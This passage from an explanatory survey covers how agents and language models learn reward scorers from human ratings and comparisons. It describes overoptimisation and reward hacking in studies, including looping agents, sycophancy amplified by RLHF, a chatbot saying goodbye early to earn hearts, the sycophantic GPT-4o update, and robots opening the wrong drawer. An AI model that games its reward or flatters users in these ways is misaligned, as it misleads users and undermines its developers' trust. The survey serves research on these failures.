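| Reacher | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

These are large differences for such a small study. However, the clips came from agents trained beforehand, so the raters never watched an agent respond to their ratings. The study also didn't test ordinary regression on the same ratings.

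R4 did well with simulated ratings too. Kharyal and colleagues tested it on six tasks against White and colleagues' method and three methods based on comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three tasks and reached a higher final return in four tasks. Its advantage over White and colleagues' method in three further tests on fixed datasets is less certain. The paper's text reports p-values below 0.03 for all three, but the table gives 0.04 for the final return in Reacher and 0.05 for the speed of learning.

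### Regression and comparisons for language models

Researchers have compared regression with Bradley-Terry training more directly for language models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better).

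The researchers trained scorers from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. They tried two ways of using preference strength, m, which runs from 1 to 3. The "margin" version subtracts m from the gap between the two scores, so the preferred response has to outscore the other by more. The "scaled" version multiplies the loss by m, as if the pair had occurred m times.

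| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, order only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7% |
| The same, with the final training step extrapolated | 94.1% |

With about 3,000 test pairs, the 0.3-point gap between the best regression model and scaled Bradley-Terry is too small to favour either. Regression did this well even though the benchmark tests only the order of two responses, which Bradley-Terry training optimises directly.

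Using both scores and preferences gave the best results, probably because they contain partly different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record these preferences.

The comparisons weren't especially consistent at first, with agreement between annotators at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept each pair's three most similar judgements and removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Data collected as comparisons may therefore still need cleaning.

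*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that scorers trained as classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry scorers on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The experiment used an existing reward model in place of human judges. Scorers also did better when trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts than on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

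More recent work has focused on using graded comparisons. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the margin and scaled losses are arbitrary, because a programmer has to decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". Their model instead learns thresholds on the gap between two scores. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a gap of 2 most likely means "better" and a gap of 4 "much better". The new losses matched or beat the older ones on several benchmarks, and models trained with them predicted within one level of the annotators' answer about 85 per cent of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry, the standard approach, is a special case of a broader probabilistic model.

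Ordinary Bradley-Terry training is still used in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system for conversational language models that uses it to train a 70-billion-parameter scorer. The scorer rates each response separately, and those ratings guide reinforcement learning.

### What the order leaves out

When actions have uncertain results, an agent needs scores that show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a rater scores three outcomes 10, 9 and 2. One action always leads to the 9, while another leads to the 10 or the 2 with equal probability. The averages are 9 and 6, so the safe action is better. A scorer that has learned only the order could score the outcomes 3, 2 and 1, which makes the two actions look equally good. It could also score them 10, 2 and 1, which makes the gamble look better.

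Bradley-Terry training can use inconsistent answers to recover some information about how much better one option is than another. If people choose A over B 95 per cent of the time but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, the scorer learns a larger gap between A and B. Converting ratings into wins and losses hides the size of the difference. In Pref-GUIDE, leads of 0.2 points and 1.5 points count equally as wins.

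A ranking also has no zero point. White and colleagues point out that someone who compares two poor attempts can say which is better, but not that both are bad. Rating classes let people mark both as bad, but the trained scorer may lose that information. White and colleagues' program rescales all the segments' total rewards to run from 0 to 1, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect training on segments of equal length. Adding a constant doesn't change R4's ranks either.

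An arbitrary zero point does little harm when a language model chooses between responses to one prompt. Lee and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy under the usual training objective. But the zero point matters when a robot or game agent can prolong an episode to collect more reward, as in the "positive circuits" problem.

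Filtering data also requires a fixed standard. Wang and colleagues' regression scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, so a user could keep every response above 3. Their best Bradley-Terry scorer gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which were meaningful only when compared with scores for other responses to the same prompt. For filtering, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends scorers that rate images one at a time, although it describes training them on comparisons. Comparisons within a prompt don't ensure that the same score means the same quality for another prompt.

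Regression is the better choice when the scores need a fixed meaning, or when the agent must add them up or weigh a likely small gain against a possible large loss. It also makes better use of a small set of ratings if the rater's standard is stable, particularly when good and bad behaviour seldom occur close together. Local comparisons are more attractive when the standard clearly shifts during a session and the agent only needs to choose between similar situations. If a few clean ratings are available, a correction method such as CleanRM may reduce the errors while keeping the absolute scale.

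## How does the learned scorer guide the agent?

Some ways an agent can use predicted ratings require only that they be in the right order, while others also depend on their size and zero point. An agent that uses the ratings only to decide what to try next can tolerate errors in their order, size and zero point.

### Choosing the top-scored action

TAMER and Deep TAMER use the simplest rule:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s,a)

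Here "argmax" means the action with the highest value.

Looking one step ahead can be enough if the rating already takes the action's consequences into account. Suppose the robot arm has to back away from the button to get around an obstacle. A person who sees the obstacle gives the backward move an 8 and a forward move, which would jam the arm, a 2. The agent then backs away without planning ahead. The scorer plays the same role as an accurate estimate of the return, Q(s,a), which also lets an agent act well by picking the action with the highest value.

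Knox and Stone point out that this reduces reinforcement learning to supervised learning, which is easier and has better-developed tools for choosing features and models. However, the scorer learns which actions to take but not what they are for. If someone blocks the usual route, it still scores highest until the trainer has rated the alternatives, so the trainer has to teach the behaviour in more detail.

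### Training an actor for continuous actions

An agent can't score every option if its action is a steering angle or a point on a map. For a comparison with GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues built a continuous version of Deep TAMER that adds a second network, the *actor*. The actor takes a state and outputs an action, A(s), and training adjusts its parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Ĥ(s, A(s))

Lowering this loss raises the predicted rating. The algorithm computes how the predicted rating changes with the action, then moves the actor's output in the direction that raises the rating. For example, if the action is an angle a in degrees and the scorer predicts 8 − 0.01·(a − 30)², an actor that outputs 10° gets a predicted rating of 4. The rating rises by about 0.4 per degree there, so training increases the angle until it reaches 30°, where the rating peaks at 8.

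Ratings mean the same thing as before, but the scorer must now be accurate between and beyond the actions people rated. If people rated only angles from 0° to 20°, the scorer's predicted peak at 30° is a guess, and the actor will move there anyway.

### Using the score as a reward

The agent can also treat each score as a reward and maximise the discounted sum:

Ĥ(s₀,a₀) + γ·Ĥ(s₁,a₁) + γ²·Ĥ(s₂,a₂) + …

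With γ = 0, this is the same as picking the top-scored action. With a higher γ, a trainer could in principle reward only the goal and leave the agent to find a route, perhaps a better one than the trainer knows. But the ratings must then be additive, so two steps rated 4 must be worth as much as one rated 8, and a step that neither helps nor hurts must get a 0.

Knox and Stone studied this use with an algorithm called VI-TAMER. It knows where every action leads, and it keeps a value V for each state, which it updates repeatedly:

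V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s,a) + γ·V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The agent picks the action that maximizes the expression in brackets. In a grid of 30 cells, the program updated every cell about 40 times between moves, so the agent's plan stayed close to the best one for the current scorer. If such an agent behaves badly, the cause is probably the objective rather than poor planning.

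### Positive circuits

Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that ends the episode. The trainer gives +1 for every step toward the goal and nothing for a step away. Finishing earns 1 point. Stepping away and back forever earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which has a return of

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

| γ | Return for finishing | Return for stepping away and back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
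| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

Above a γ of about 0.62, the agent gets more reward by never finishing. The trainer could give a larger reward at the goal, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be about 50 times the ordinary reward. Mild disapproval isn't enough either, because the loop is still worth 24.6 points if each step away gets −0.5. The loop stops being worthwhile only when the trainer punishes steps away about as strongly as they praise steps forward, which many people don't do. The reward-focused dog trainers described earlier, who praised good actions and ignored mistakes, would create loops like this one.

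In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone counted the ratings of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents couldn't clear 10 lines per game.

The researchers used the scorers of the 19 Mountain Car trainers as reward functions for new agents. At γ = 1, all 19 scorers led to the worst possible result: the car failed to reach the hilltop within the limit of 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them led to the same result. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the scorers at γ = 1, and each one was going in circles. The predicted ratings per episode rose as performance fell, so the agents were succeeding at the objective they had been given. Some agents started out well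 and got worse as they learned.

These scorers came from people who had trained agents with γ = 0, and those people might have rated a more far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore each trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 in the 30-cell grid, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose, and the difference between 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant even though each group had only 7 to 10 people.

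The trainers did adapt, with most giving more punishment than praise at γ = 0.99 and above. But 35 of the 42 final scorers still contained at least one loop with a positive total score, including half of the scorers from trainers who mostly punished.

### Removing the incentive to loop

A low γ solves the problem because the agent ignores the later rounds of the loop. Knox and Stone also tested making the task *continuing*, which allows a high γ. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and keeps collecting rewards, so finishing no longer ends them. In the example above, if the trainer praises every step of the route, following it repeatedly at γ = 0.99 is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, about twice as much as stepping away and back. A constant bias also becomes harmless, because every policy receives it at every step.

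The researchers repeated the grid experiment in this form, with 107 people left after exclusions. Agents with γ = 0.99 now did at least as well as those with lower values, and they seemed to have learned more about the goal. Of the 19 agents that mastered the task at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells tested away from the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

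Making all ratings negative would also remove the loops, but Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is good. If the episode can also end in a trap, an agent that loses points at every step may head for the trap because it is closer.

The continuing version worked well only with thorough planning. In larger tasks, a program can't update every state between moves, so it usually concentrates on those near the agent. When Knox and Stone used such a planner, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250 steps. All values start at zero and most ratings are positive, so familiar cells look better than ones the agent has never reached.

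In another test, they added a trap and let episodes end normally. The less thorough planner did better, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. They recommend a low γ for current applications and see continuing tasks with a high γ as a research direction.

### GUIDE: adding ratings to an environment reward

If a task already has an environment reward, the program can add the rating h to it:

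r = r_env + h

When the person leaves, Ĥ(s,a) replaces h. This assumes that one rating point is worth one point of environment reward. Using Ĥ can help a great deal when environment reward is rare, because the agent gets some guidance at every step.

In GUIDE, DDPG learns from the combined reward with γ = 0.99, while a regression model learns to predict the trainer's ratings. Zhang and colleagues hold out one in five recorded runs to check for overfitting. The trainer stops rating after ten minutes, and the model supplies the ratings for the next ten.

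As written, the formula for the model's loss has no square, so it is the absolute error instead of the squared error. This may just be loose notation.

The 50 participants had no experience with the algorithm or the tasks. In Bowling, the agent gets a point for each pin. In Find Treasure, it searches a maze that it can only partly see, gains 10 points for finding the treasure, and loses 1 point per step. Hide-and-Seek has the same rewards, but the target moves. In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of DDPG without ratings, and GUIDE matched DDPG's success rate in half the time. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

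GUIDE also beat the continuous version of Deep TAMER by up to 50 points in the mazes. That version didn't use the environment reward, so the gap doesn't show which way of using ratings is better.

Positive circuits are unlikely in these tasks, even with a γ of 0.99. A game of Bowling always has ten rolls. In the mazes, if the ratings run from −1 to 1, even constant top ratings only cancel the penalty of 1 point per step. The risk would be higher in a task without such a penalty.

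It is hard to tell how much the learned scorer contributed. Zhang and colleagues show that its predictions look sensible on new recordings, but they didn't test an agent that switched to environment reward alone for the last ten minutes. Some of the benefit may have come from better early exploration. After two minutes of ratings, GUIDE agents uncovered the maze faster than plain DDPG agents, although the two groups later explored at a similar rate.

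Results also depended on the trainer. The 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole, and tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes predicted success best. The preprint reports an impossible correlation coefficient, above 1, for the overall link between test scores and training success, so the strength of that link is uncertain. In the mazes, more people trained an agent to a given level with GUIDE than with the continuous version of Deep TAMER.

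### Relabelling the policy buffer

DDPG and DQN learn from a policy buffer that stores each transition with a reward. If that reward is a rating predicted by the scorer, it can go out of date because it stays the same when the scorer changes.

Suppose the scorer used to give a sideways move 0.8 but now gives it 0.2. If three quarters of the stored copies of that move still have the old score, the agent learns from an average reward of 0.65. It may then prefer the sideways move to one that the current scorer gives 0.5.

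The solution is to *relabel* the buffer by running the new scorer on every stored transition and replacing the old rewards. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a system that controls traffic lights at a simulated junction. A language model compares recordings of traffic, and a scorer learns from its choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their program collects new comparisons every 5,000 steps and relabels the whole buffer each time it updates the scorer, so all the stored rewards come from the same version of the scorer. PEBBLE, the comparison method from the previous section, also relabels its buffer.

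Relabelling takes some computation but no extra human work. If the reward also includes an environment reward, the program has to store that part separately to add the new score to it. The agent's estimates of future return still need further training to reflect the new rewards. Relabelling applies the new scorer even if it is worse than the old one, so a bad update affects the entire buffer.

An agent that simply picks the top-scored action doesn't need any of this, because it uses the current scorer each time it acts.

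### DQN-TAMER: combining two estimates at the moment of choice

GUIDE adds ratings to the reward, so a rater's mistakes become part of what the agent tries to maximise. *DQN-TAMER* keeps the two apart. One network learns Q(s,a), the expected return from the environment reward, and another learns Ĥ(s,a) from ratings. The agent combines them only when it chooses an action:

π(s) = argmaxₐ [α_q·Q(s,a) + α_h·Ĥ(s,a)]

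Both weights start at 1, and α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. Ratings therefore guide the agent early on, when Q is still unreliable, and lose their influence later. This schedule assumes that the scorer's predictions are useful at first, but not that they are right in the long run.

Suppose Q is 2.0 for turning left and 2.4 for turning right, while the scorer gives left 0.8 and right −0.6. At first the totals are 2.8 and 1.8, so the agent turns left. If the estimates don't change, it switches to turning right when α_h falls below 0.29, after about 12,500 steps. The relative sizes of Q and Ĥ also matter, so if the environment rewards were ten times larger, the agent would turn right from the start.

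The experiments used simulated trainers in two small grid games. In Maze, the agent looks for a goal, and in Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drops them off. The trainers gave +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the current target and −1 otherwise. Ratings arrived up to two steps late, and the agents assumed a delay distribution that differed from the true one. The researchers also varied how often ratings came, and in some runs they stopped the ratings after 30 episodes.

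| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Delayed ratings | DQN with ratings added to its reward lost its advantage over plain DQN |
| Rare ratings | Every method that used ratings got worse, especially Deep TAMER |
| Ratings stop after 30 episodes | Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment reward |

DQN-TAMER generally did best across 30 runs of each test. However, it spread each rating over recent steps, while the version that added ratings to the reward didn't account for delay in the ratings. The comparison therefore doesn't show that combining the estimates when choosing an action is better than adding ratings to the reward.

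The simulated trainers also measured distance as if there were no walls, so they would rate a necessary detour −1. An agent that relies on ratings alone could get stuck behind a wall, but one whose scorer's influence fades can eventually learn to go around it.

Only a demonstration involved misread ratings. A small robot car learned to navigate a physical maze while a camera filmed a person's face. The program counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1, and it got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The car still learned, but the demonstration included no comparison with another method or with correctly read expressions, so it is weak evidence of robustness to misread ratings.

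### Steering exploration only

People's judgements can also decide what the agent tries, with no part in the reward it learns from. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, do this with corrections such as "more to the left" instead of ratings. Their model φ(s,a) predicts how an action should change. They train it with squared error on N corrections:

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) − ε·hᵢ‖²

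Here hᵢ is the direction of the correction, or zero if the action was already right, and ε sets the size of the change. The agent proposes an action a₀, and the program adjusts it repeatedly:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s,aₖ)

The adjustments stop when the changes become very small or after a maximum number of them. The model guides every second episode, so the agent still explores on its own in the others. Guidance ends after a set number of episodes. All the transitions go into the policy buffer, and the agent learns from them using only the environment reward.

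Schiavi and colleagues tested this on a billiards game, where the agent chooses the direction of each shot, and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. A program that could work out good actions supplied the corrections. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training needed by about a third. Good/bad ratings could achieve the same speed-up, but five times as many were needed. The robot learned with 350 to 500 corrections, or with almost ten times as many ratings. Without guidance, it made little progress.

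The billiards test suggests why corrections are so much more informative than ratings. A shot counted as good if it was within 5° of the best direction. A random shot has a 10 in 360 chance of this, so 500 ratings of random shots would include only about 14 good ones. Nearly all the others would only mark the shot as bad, whereas a correction also shows which way to turn.

The advantage of learning from people was less clear for the robot. A simple rule, to walk toward the goal, guided it about as well as a model trained on demonstrations, and 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough to reach that level. In billiards, though, corrections did better than a simple rule. The researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves in less than 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions.

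CueLearner still needs an environment reward. HuGE, the method that Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) present in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, only needs a goal state. People see two states that the agent has visited and say which is closer to the goal. A model learns a rough distance d(s,g) between state s and goal g from these comparisons. The program then picks a visited state to return to, with probability proportional to

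e^(−α·d(s,g))

The program is more likely to pick states that seem closer to the goal, and α sets how strongly it relies on the comparisons. The agent goes to the chosen state and acts randomly from there, which gradually extends the area it has explored.

The policy learns from these runs by *hindsight relabelling*. If the agent was aiming for the kitchen but ended up in the hall, the program treats the hall as the goal and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led there. This changes the goals attached to stored runs, whereas the relabelling described earlier changes the rewards. The policy's training loss doesn't include the comparisons, so a wrong comparison sends the agent to explore an unhelpful place but doesn't make that place part of its objective.

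In six simulated tasks with artificial comparisons, this worked better than turning the comparisons into a reward function. As Torne and colleagues added more noise, the agent took longer but still learned the task. They also collected 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen task from 109 people in 13 countries, most of whom needed only a couple of minutes. The agent learned better from these than from the artificial comparisons.

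The policy still depends partly on the comparisons, even though they are kept out of the loss. It can only learn routes that the agent has found, so poor guidance can leave it with a roundabout route or no example of reaching the goal. HuGE also suits only tasks whose success can be described as reaching a particular state. If the aim is for a robot to move politely or a language model to give helpful answers, there may be no goal state or environment reward to use, and the scorer then has to serve as the objective.

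## What happens when the agent exploits the scorer's errors?

An agent that maximises predicted ratings will seek out the highest predictions, which are disproportionately likely to be too high. A scorer can therefore be accurate on average over the stored ratings and still lead the agent into bad behaviour. This problem comes from prediction errors, unlike the "positive circuits" problem, which can arise even when every predicted rating is correct.

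### The top-scored action is usually overrated

Suppose an agent can choose between 10 actions that all deserve a rating of 5. The scorer's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Its predictions are unbiased for actions chosen at random, but the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. The largest of 10 such errors averages about 1.5 points, so the chosen action has a predicted rating of about 6.5 on average.

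| Equally good actions to choose from | Average overrating of the top-scored one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The agent loses nothing by choosing the top-scored action when all the actions are equally good. If their true ratings and the scorer's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scored of 100 actions looks about 3.5 points better than average but is only about 1.8 points better, because the scorer's errors account for half of its apparent advantage.

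Rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose the scorer is exact for 99 actions in 100 and overrates the other one by 5 points. This adds only 0.25 to its average squared error, much less than the random error in people's ratings added in the button study, so a test on stored ratings would hardly show it. Yet an agent choosing among 100 random actions has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one overrated action. It will pick that action unless another's true score is at least 5 points higher.

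### Behaviour that nobody has rated

The feedback buffer records what the agent did while people were rating it. As the agent learns to get higher scores, it moves to transitions that are rare or absent in the buffer, where the scorer has to extrapolate. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good behaviour on the new data.

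For instance, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a scorer that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If few stored responses contain an apology, this error lowers the scorer's accuracy on the stored data only slightly. But once a language model learns to apologise all the time, the error affects nearly every response it produces.

As training continues, the predicted rating may keep rising while true quality levels off or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of this effect, known as *overoptimisation*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

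### Reweighting the old data

Collecting new ratings takes human time. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a correction that reuses the old data. The method retrains the scorer with more weight on responses that the policy has become more likely to produce. The *importance weights* use the ratio of a response's current probability to its original probability, as in Deep COACH. Each rating compares two responses, so the method multiplies their ratios.

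The robot arm shows why this can help. The simple scorer b + w·x couldn't fit its three ratings exactly. It predicted 7.67 for the move toward the button, which the rater had scored 8, and 4.67 for the sideways move, which the rater had scored 4. Suppose the arm originally made all three moves equally often but now makes only these two, each half the time. Their importance weights are then 1.5, and the weight for moving away is 0. The scorer retrained with these weights predicts exactly 8 and 4. It predicts 0 for moving away, which the rater had scored 2, but the arm no longer makes that move.

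Weights for language models can become enormous because a response contains many words. The researchers therefore raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. This stabilizes training but makes the weights nearly equal.

Ackermann and colleagues also change the limit on how far the policy can move. Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of a reference policy. The reference is normally the policy that produced the rated responses, but they replace it with the current policy each time they retrain the scorer.

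In a summarisation task, an existing 8-billion-parameter scorer replaced human raters, both in labelling the training comparisons and in judging the final summaries against reference summaries. A 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 73.6 per cent with the full method. A separate set of single runs shows where the improvement came from.

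| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| New reference policy, original scorer | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the reference policy alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest may come from the weights, the method's other changes or chance.

The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, supplied the labels and judged the results. But Ackermann and colleagues tested it only on preference data labelled by models, so we don't know how useful it is for people's numerical ratings. It also requires the original policy's probabilities for every stored response. Reweighting can't supply information about behaviour unlike anything in the buffer, and it doesn't correct any bias in the labels.

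### Errors that raters share

Collecting four times as many independent ratings halves the random error, so the top-scored of 100 equally good actions is overrated by half as much. More ratings don't remove a bias that raters share, and the agent can amplify that bias.

With a KL penalty, the ideal policy after training is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · e^(Ĥ(s,a)/β)

Suppose 20 per cent of a language model's responses flatter the user, raters score those responses 1 point too high, and all the responses are otherwise equally good. A weaker penalty lets the model exploit that extra point more fully.

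| Penalty weight β | Share of flattering responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why language models often become more *sycophantic*, or prone to agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, after training on human preferences. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so the effect doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

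They also tested existing scorers on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. The researchers then had a language model generate several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the rest.

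*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions may also bias many raters in the same direction, so checking whether raters agree won't remove the bias.

### When the rating is a poor goal

A scorer can predict ratings very well and still be a poor objective. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart, called a Love reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't optimised for these reactions, the scorer's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual reaction rate.

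The researchers then trained two new versions on a mixture of the Love score, a helpfulness score and a safety score. They compared these with a version trained without the Love score, giving each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

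Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes repeatedly, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score also fell more at the higher weight.

The scorer correctly predicted that these changes would bring more hearts. The mistake was treating hearts as a measure of response quality. Han and colleagues recommend tuning the weight. They saw obvious exploitation only at 0.3, but more than half of the increase in "bye" had already happened at 0.1. They also suggest counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, but left this for future work.

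### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence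 of a broad effect. The account doesn't measure each change's contribution, so we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

The checks before release failed too. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Their approval was a weak check, because the model had been trained partly on whether users liked its responses. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

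OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version of the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, and an optional trial phase for users. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. These were plans, so the account contains no evidence of how well they work.

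### Exploitation alongside real progress

An agent can get better at the task while also exploiting the scorer's errors. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of several, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

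In the usual test, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognise. When compared only with wrong-drawer failures, successes scored higher just 54 per cent of the time.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training favours behaviour that scores above the average of what it replaces, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Both were also more common when the researchers ran the trained policies on a real robot, with 120 attempts per row.

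| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

For the last row, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position after each simulated attempt. They rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. This repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and an instruction that names the right object.

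### Fresh ratings

If people keep rating the agent's current behaviour, as TAMER's trainers do, an overrated action soon receives a low rating and its score falls. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of judgements needed for language models by choosing what to ask raters about.

Their program trains an *ensemble*, ten scorers that start from different random parameters. For each prompt, it generates 100 responses, picks two scorers at random, and asks a rater to compare the response each scores highest. This concentrates the comparisons on responses that might be the best. The program keeps only the latest 3,200 comparisons. It matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000 comparisons while using about a tenth as many. The raters were simulated, so the experiment didn't test whether people's shared biases would persist.

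Fresh ratings don't always prevent exploitation. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) repeatedly retrained a small squared-error scorer on the true ratings of the agent's latest actions. The agent first approached the best action, then drifted away from it. This was particularly likely when the scorer had too few parameters to represent the true ratings.

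Their remedy adjusts each score by

−c · (Ĥ − U) · ‖∇Ĥ‖²

where U is the true rating, c sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇Ĥ‖² measures how strongly a new rating of the action would change its score. The agent therefore loses interest in overrated actions whose scores would fall once someone rated them. With this correction, it reached the best action.

The true rating is normally unknown, so a practical version uses the change in an action's score since the scorer's last update. In a test on 817 questions, language models trained this way had a small advantage over ordinary retraining, winning 242 comparisons, losing 201 and tying 374. A version with access to the simulated rater's preferences won 440 and lost 256. A language model judged both sets of comparisons.

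### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble can also make the agent more cautious. Suppose three scorers give one action 7, 7 and 8, and another 10, 9 and 4. The second has the higher mean, 7.7 against 7.3, but the scorers disagree about it. A *pessimistic* score subtracts a multiple λ of the uncertainty:

pessimistic score = mean − λ · standard deviation

With λ = 1, the first action gets 6.9 and the second 5.0, so the agent picks the first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a score of this form to choose among several responses from a language model. The uncertainty estimate has to be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones.

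Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a more general formula:

−β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is a score from the ensemble, and E is the average over its members. The result is close to the mean score when β is very large and to the lowest score when β is very small. For values of β in between, it is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, the two actions get 7.2 and 5.1.

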